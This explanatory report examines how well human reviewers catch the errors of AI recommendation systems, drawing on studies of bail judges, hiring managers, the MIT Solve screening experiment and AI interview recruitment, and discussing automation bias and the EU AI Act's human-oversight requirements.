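### When overriding makes decisions worse

A reviewer who often rejects recommendations may still be poor at picking out the bad ones. Suppose an AI system recommends 100 road schemes, of which 20 are bad. One reviewer rejects 30 at random. On average, six of those are bad, so the 70 approved schemes include 14 bad ones, which is still 20 percent. Another reviewer rejects only ten, but eight of those are bad, so the 90 approved schemes include 12 bad ones, or 13 percent. The first reviewer overrides the system three times as often, but rejects 24 good schemes without lowering the share of bad ones.

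*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation about whether to release a defendant before trial. Such overrides are hard to assess, because if a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. The study used new statistical methods to deal with this gap. It found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

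A court that could identify those few judges might let only them override the algorithm. But identifying them required many past decisions and the outcomes for many of the defendants. A city that approves one road scheme a year will never have enough outcomes to tell which of its reviewers have good judgment.

Hiring managers also tend to do worse when they override a test. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test gave each applicant a color, and managers could still hire someone with the worst color, red (*Testing vs. Discretion*, Chicago Policy Review). People hired with the test stayed about 15 percent longer than people hired without it. Among managers with similar applicant pools, the more often a manager seemed to override the test, the worse their hires were on average.

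The measure of a good hire was mainly how long the person stayed, which is itself a proxy. A manager might reasonably prefer an excellent worker who leaves after a year to a mediocre one who stays for three. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, warns that such results come from particular tests and jobs and don't show that less human discretion is always better.

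Another reason for caution in applying these results to wide searches is that the judges and managers were overriding scores that worked fairly well on ordinary cases. If a proxy fails at extreme scores, an override there replaces a bad recommendation, so even a mediocre reviewer might improve the outcome. A firm that banned overrides after finding that they harmed its ordinary decisions could therefore lose a useful safeguard just as AI widened its search.

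### Why reviewers accept wrong recommendations

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but adds that its size and persistence seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

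*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a way to measure how often people abandon a correct judgment for an AI's wrong recommendation. Researchers ask people for a judgment, show them the AI's answer, and count the changes from right to wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar method with people from the US Military Academy and the general public. It counted cases in which participants first identified something for themselves, then switched to the AI's wrong answer. The rate was 9.0 percent in one sample and 3.9 percent in the other.

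Those rates are fairly reassuring, but the participants had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. A reviewer who starts from an AI-made shortlist has no earlier judgment to defend. The experiment also didn't test whether people overlook a problem that the AI doesn't mention, which is the main danger if a score omits something important, such as flooding.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggested labels for data. Participants with a favorable attitude toward AI corrected fewer of an AI system's wrong suggestions, and participants were also less likely to correct them when a correction took extra work. An institution can easily create the same problem, as DOGE did when it made keeping a regulation more work than agreeing to delete it.

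A recommendation may also change the consequences a decision has for the person making it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright finds the results consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For example, a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the person commits a crime. Similarly, a city official who approves the top-ranked scheme can point to the ranking if it goes wrong, but would have to justify rejecting the scheme without that support.

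In the worst case, reviewers have no time to form a judgment. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim that a computer system had selected for denial. Cigna disputed the reporting. It is hard to see how such a short review could prevent any mistakes.

Reviewers also need much higher pay to stay vigilant as AI becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, because nearly all the output they check turns out to be correct. Suppose a reviewer will do a proper check only if it earns them at least $10 on average, and a proper check always reveals a fault if there is one. The bonus for each fault found would have to be $100 if one option in ten is faulty, and $10,000 if one in 1,000 is. Some organizations may therefore prefer a less reliable system because it keeps reviewers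 engaged.

Faults would be common on the city's shortlist from 10,000 schemes, so a reviewer would have good reason to look for them. But the reviewer might not know how common they are. Someone who has spent 20 years approving the best of ten schemes, nearly all of them sound, could easily review this much more dangerous list in the same way.

People can also change how they respond to a tool over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back toward their earlier behavior. A trial during the first few months may therefore be a poor guide to how people will review recommendations later.

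### Screening innovations with and without explanations

The experiment closest to reviewing an AI-made shortlist took place at MIT Solve, which runs yearly competitions for projects with a social purpose. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, took 48 of the 531 entries to a global health competition and asked 228 people to decide which should advance. Seventy-two of these screeners had experience with MIT Solve, and most of the rest were students. A countdown encouraged them to spend two and a half minutes on each entry.

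GPT-4 judged all 48 entries beforehand against five criteria and recommended that 20 advance. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation alone, or the recommendation with a written explanation. Because GPT-4 had judged every entry, the researchers could compare its recommendations with the decisions screeners made without AI.

| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation |
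|---|---|---|---|
| Entries that screeners passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Agreement with GPT-4 overall | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreement when GPT-4 recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement when GPT-4 recommended rejecting | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |

The third row is the most relevant to shortlists, because every option on a shortlist already has the AI's approval. Screeners working alone rejected 22 percent of the entries that GPT-4 favored. When they could see that GPT-4 favored an entry, they rejected only 12 percent. Seeing the recommendation cut rejections by almost half. Some of the lost rejections may have been mistakes, but a reviewer who rejects fewer options also has fewer chances to catch a bad one.

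Explanations mattered most when GPT-4 rejected an entry on a criterion that depended more on opinion than fact. Unaided screeners passed 76 percent of these entries. A recommendation alone lowered that rate by about 20 percentage points, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by about 32. When the objection was factual, the explanation made no significant difference. The effects on rejections were similar for experts and other screeners.

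Explanations made the recommendations more persuasive but not more useful. A later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), covers 3,002 decisions and reports that both AI groups made better decisions than people working alone, but that explanations did not improve decisions further. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version in which only bare recommendations improved decisions. There, explanations led screeners to reject more ideas that an expert panel would have advanced, and made them less likely to overrule GPT-4 when it was wrong. The versions differ on whether explained recommendations are better than no AI, but none finds them better than bare ones.

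*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found, in a large experiment on classification tasks, that making the explanations more or less persuasive had no meaningful effect on accuracy compared with showing the AI's prediction alone. Exploratory analysis suggested that more persuasive explanations may have made it harder to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

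Among MIT Solve screeners who saw explanations, those who clicked around an entry more were more likely to overrule GPT-4's factual objections. They may have found GPT-4's mistakes by reading more closely, but they may also have already disagreed and been looking for reasons. In interviews, several screeners suggested forming their own opinion before seeing the AI's recommendation. That should help for the same reason that hiding the scores on a shortlist helps, but it would take more time.

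### Choosing 35 people from 25,000 applicants

Wider searches are already common in hiring, where one advertisement can attract tens of thousands of applications. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on micro1, a recruitment platform whose AI system interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes, rates each applicant's skills and writes a report for a human recruiter.

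The first experiment covered four technical jobs and the 1,108 applicants who had completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly divided the applicants between two groups of recruiters. Both groups saw each applicant's résumé and a score for how well its keywords matched the job, but only one group saw the AI's report. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone on the shortlists without knowing which group had chosen them. Of the applicants chosen with the report, 46 percent passed the interview, compared with 29 percent of those chosen without it.

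In the second experiment, 34,493 people applied for a single junior programming job. One group of recruiters received 8,957 applicants and used résumés. The other received 25,536 applicants whom the platform had invited to an AI interview, but only a quarter completed it. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each set of applicants. The finalists' pass rates were 54 percent with AI interviews and 34 percent without, but with so few finalists, the difference could be due to chance.

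Choosing 35 from 25,536 gives a selection ratio of about one in 730. If such extreme selection had made the AI's ratings useless, its finalists should have done badly in the human interview, and they didn't. But the recruiters concentrated on the 287 applicants who had met a fixed standard in the AI interview, rather than taking the 35 highest scores. Choosing 35 from 287 is a much milder selection, about one in eight.

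The two sides differed in the information available as well as in search width, so the experiment can't show what widening the search did by itself. Aka and colleagues estimate that if applicants' quality followed a normal distribution, the larger pool would account for about 4.5 percentage points of the difference in pass rates, a small benefit from wider search. They had no data on how well anyone later did the job, and passing an interview is only a proxy for that. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1, and the team regards its results as close to the most that AI interviews can achieve.

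The résumé scores show how a proxy can stop being useful among the highest scorers without becoming harmful. In the second experiment, more than 35 applicants on each side had the highest possible score, so recruiters could have filled the whole shortlist with perfect scorers but couldn't have used the scores to choose among them. A wider search would only have added more ties. Applicants also received credit for claims they couldn't support. About 21 percent of those who completed the AI interview had listed at least one required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent programmer who checked 60 interviews agreed with 96 percent of the AI's judgments about particular skills.

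Recruiters in the first experiment used the new evidence in the AI's report to depart from the résumé score. The finalists they chose with the report scored 5.6 points lower on their résumés than the other group's finalists, but were 25 percentage points more likely to have at least mid-level ratings in every skill tested. This is the kind of filtering a wide search needs, because the recruiters had information that the résumé score lacked.

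The hiring managers then rejected about half of the finalists whom recruiters had chosen with the AI's help, counting people who didn't turn up as rejected. They had not seen the AI's reports, and they could question each person. Screeners at MIT Solve, who could see GPT-4's recommendations and had only a few minutes, rejected 12 percent of the entries it recommended. The two tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the hiring managers had much better conditions for an independent review.

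Applicants' use of AI can also make such evidence less informative. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* reports experiments in hiring and start-up investing in which applicants' access to ChatGPT lowered the accuracy of employers and investors by 4 to 9 percent. But accuracy improved for applicants from non-English-speaking countries, perhaps because better English made their abilities easier to see. An employer that relies on cover letters as independent evidence may therefore need to replace them with evidence that is harder to polish with AI, such as a live interview or a work sample.

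### Which studies tested extreme options?

Most of these studies gave people ordinary cases or selected only mildly.

| Study | What people reviewed | How extreme were the scores? |
|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Reports of possible child abuse | Moderately, for cases in the top three of 20 score bands |
| Angelova and colleagues | Bail cases | Ordinary, since judges decide on good and bad risks alike |
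| Hoffman and colleagues | Applicants for service jobs | Ordinary, because the test used broad color bands |
| Lane and colleagues | Entries to an innovation competition | Ordinary, because the researchers drew 48 of 531 at random |
| Aka and colleagues | Applicants for programming jobs | Fairly extreme, with 35 finalists from 25,536 applicants |

Even Aka and colleagues didn't test whether the highest AI scores were less reliable than slightly lower ones. To test the argument about search directly, researchers would need to vary the number of options behind each shortlist while keeping the reviewers and their information the same.

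A grant office could test whether wider search weakens human review by using past projects whose results it knows. It could have an AI system pick the top five from random sets of ten, 100 and 1,000 projects, then ask reviewers which ones to fund. If reviewers rejected most of the bad projects picked from sets of ten but few of those picked from sets of 1,000, wider search would be making the review less effective. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends comparing people who work alone, people who see an AI's prediction, and people who see both the prediction and an explanation tied to evidence. The office could run these comparisons for each set size.

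### What the law asks of human reviewers

Many governments already rely on human review without evidence that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that these policies assume, without checking, that people can do this effectively. The policies may then do harm by making officials feel safe adopting faulty algorithms and by letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the results. Green recommends making institutions responsible for oversight instead of relying mainly on individual reviewers.

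Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, including tools for screening job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system.

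These requirements would rule out a process in which the reviewer has no power to reject a recommendation. They don't set a minimum share of mistakes that reviewers have to catch, so a company could give its staff a reject button and a warning about automation bias and still catch few of the system's mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* goes further, recommending that reviewers train on cases where the system is known to be wrong, see its confidence and limits when they make each decision, and be able to override it without hurting their careers, for example by falling behind on a target for cases completed.

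The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Under changes that took effect in July 2026, they will apply from December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review. Even then, a tool that ranks road schemes or research proposals would probably fall outside the high-risk category, so a city or grant office would have to decide for itself how much review to require.
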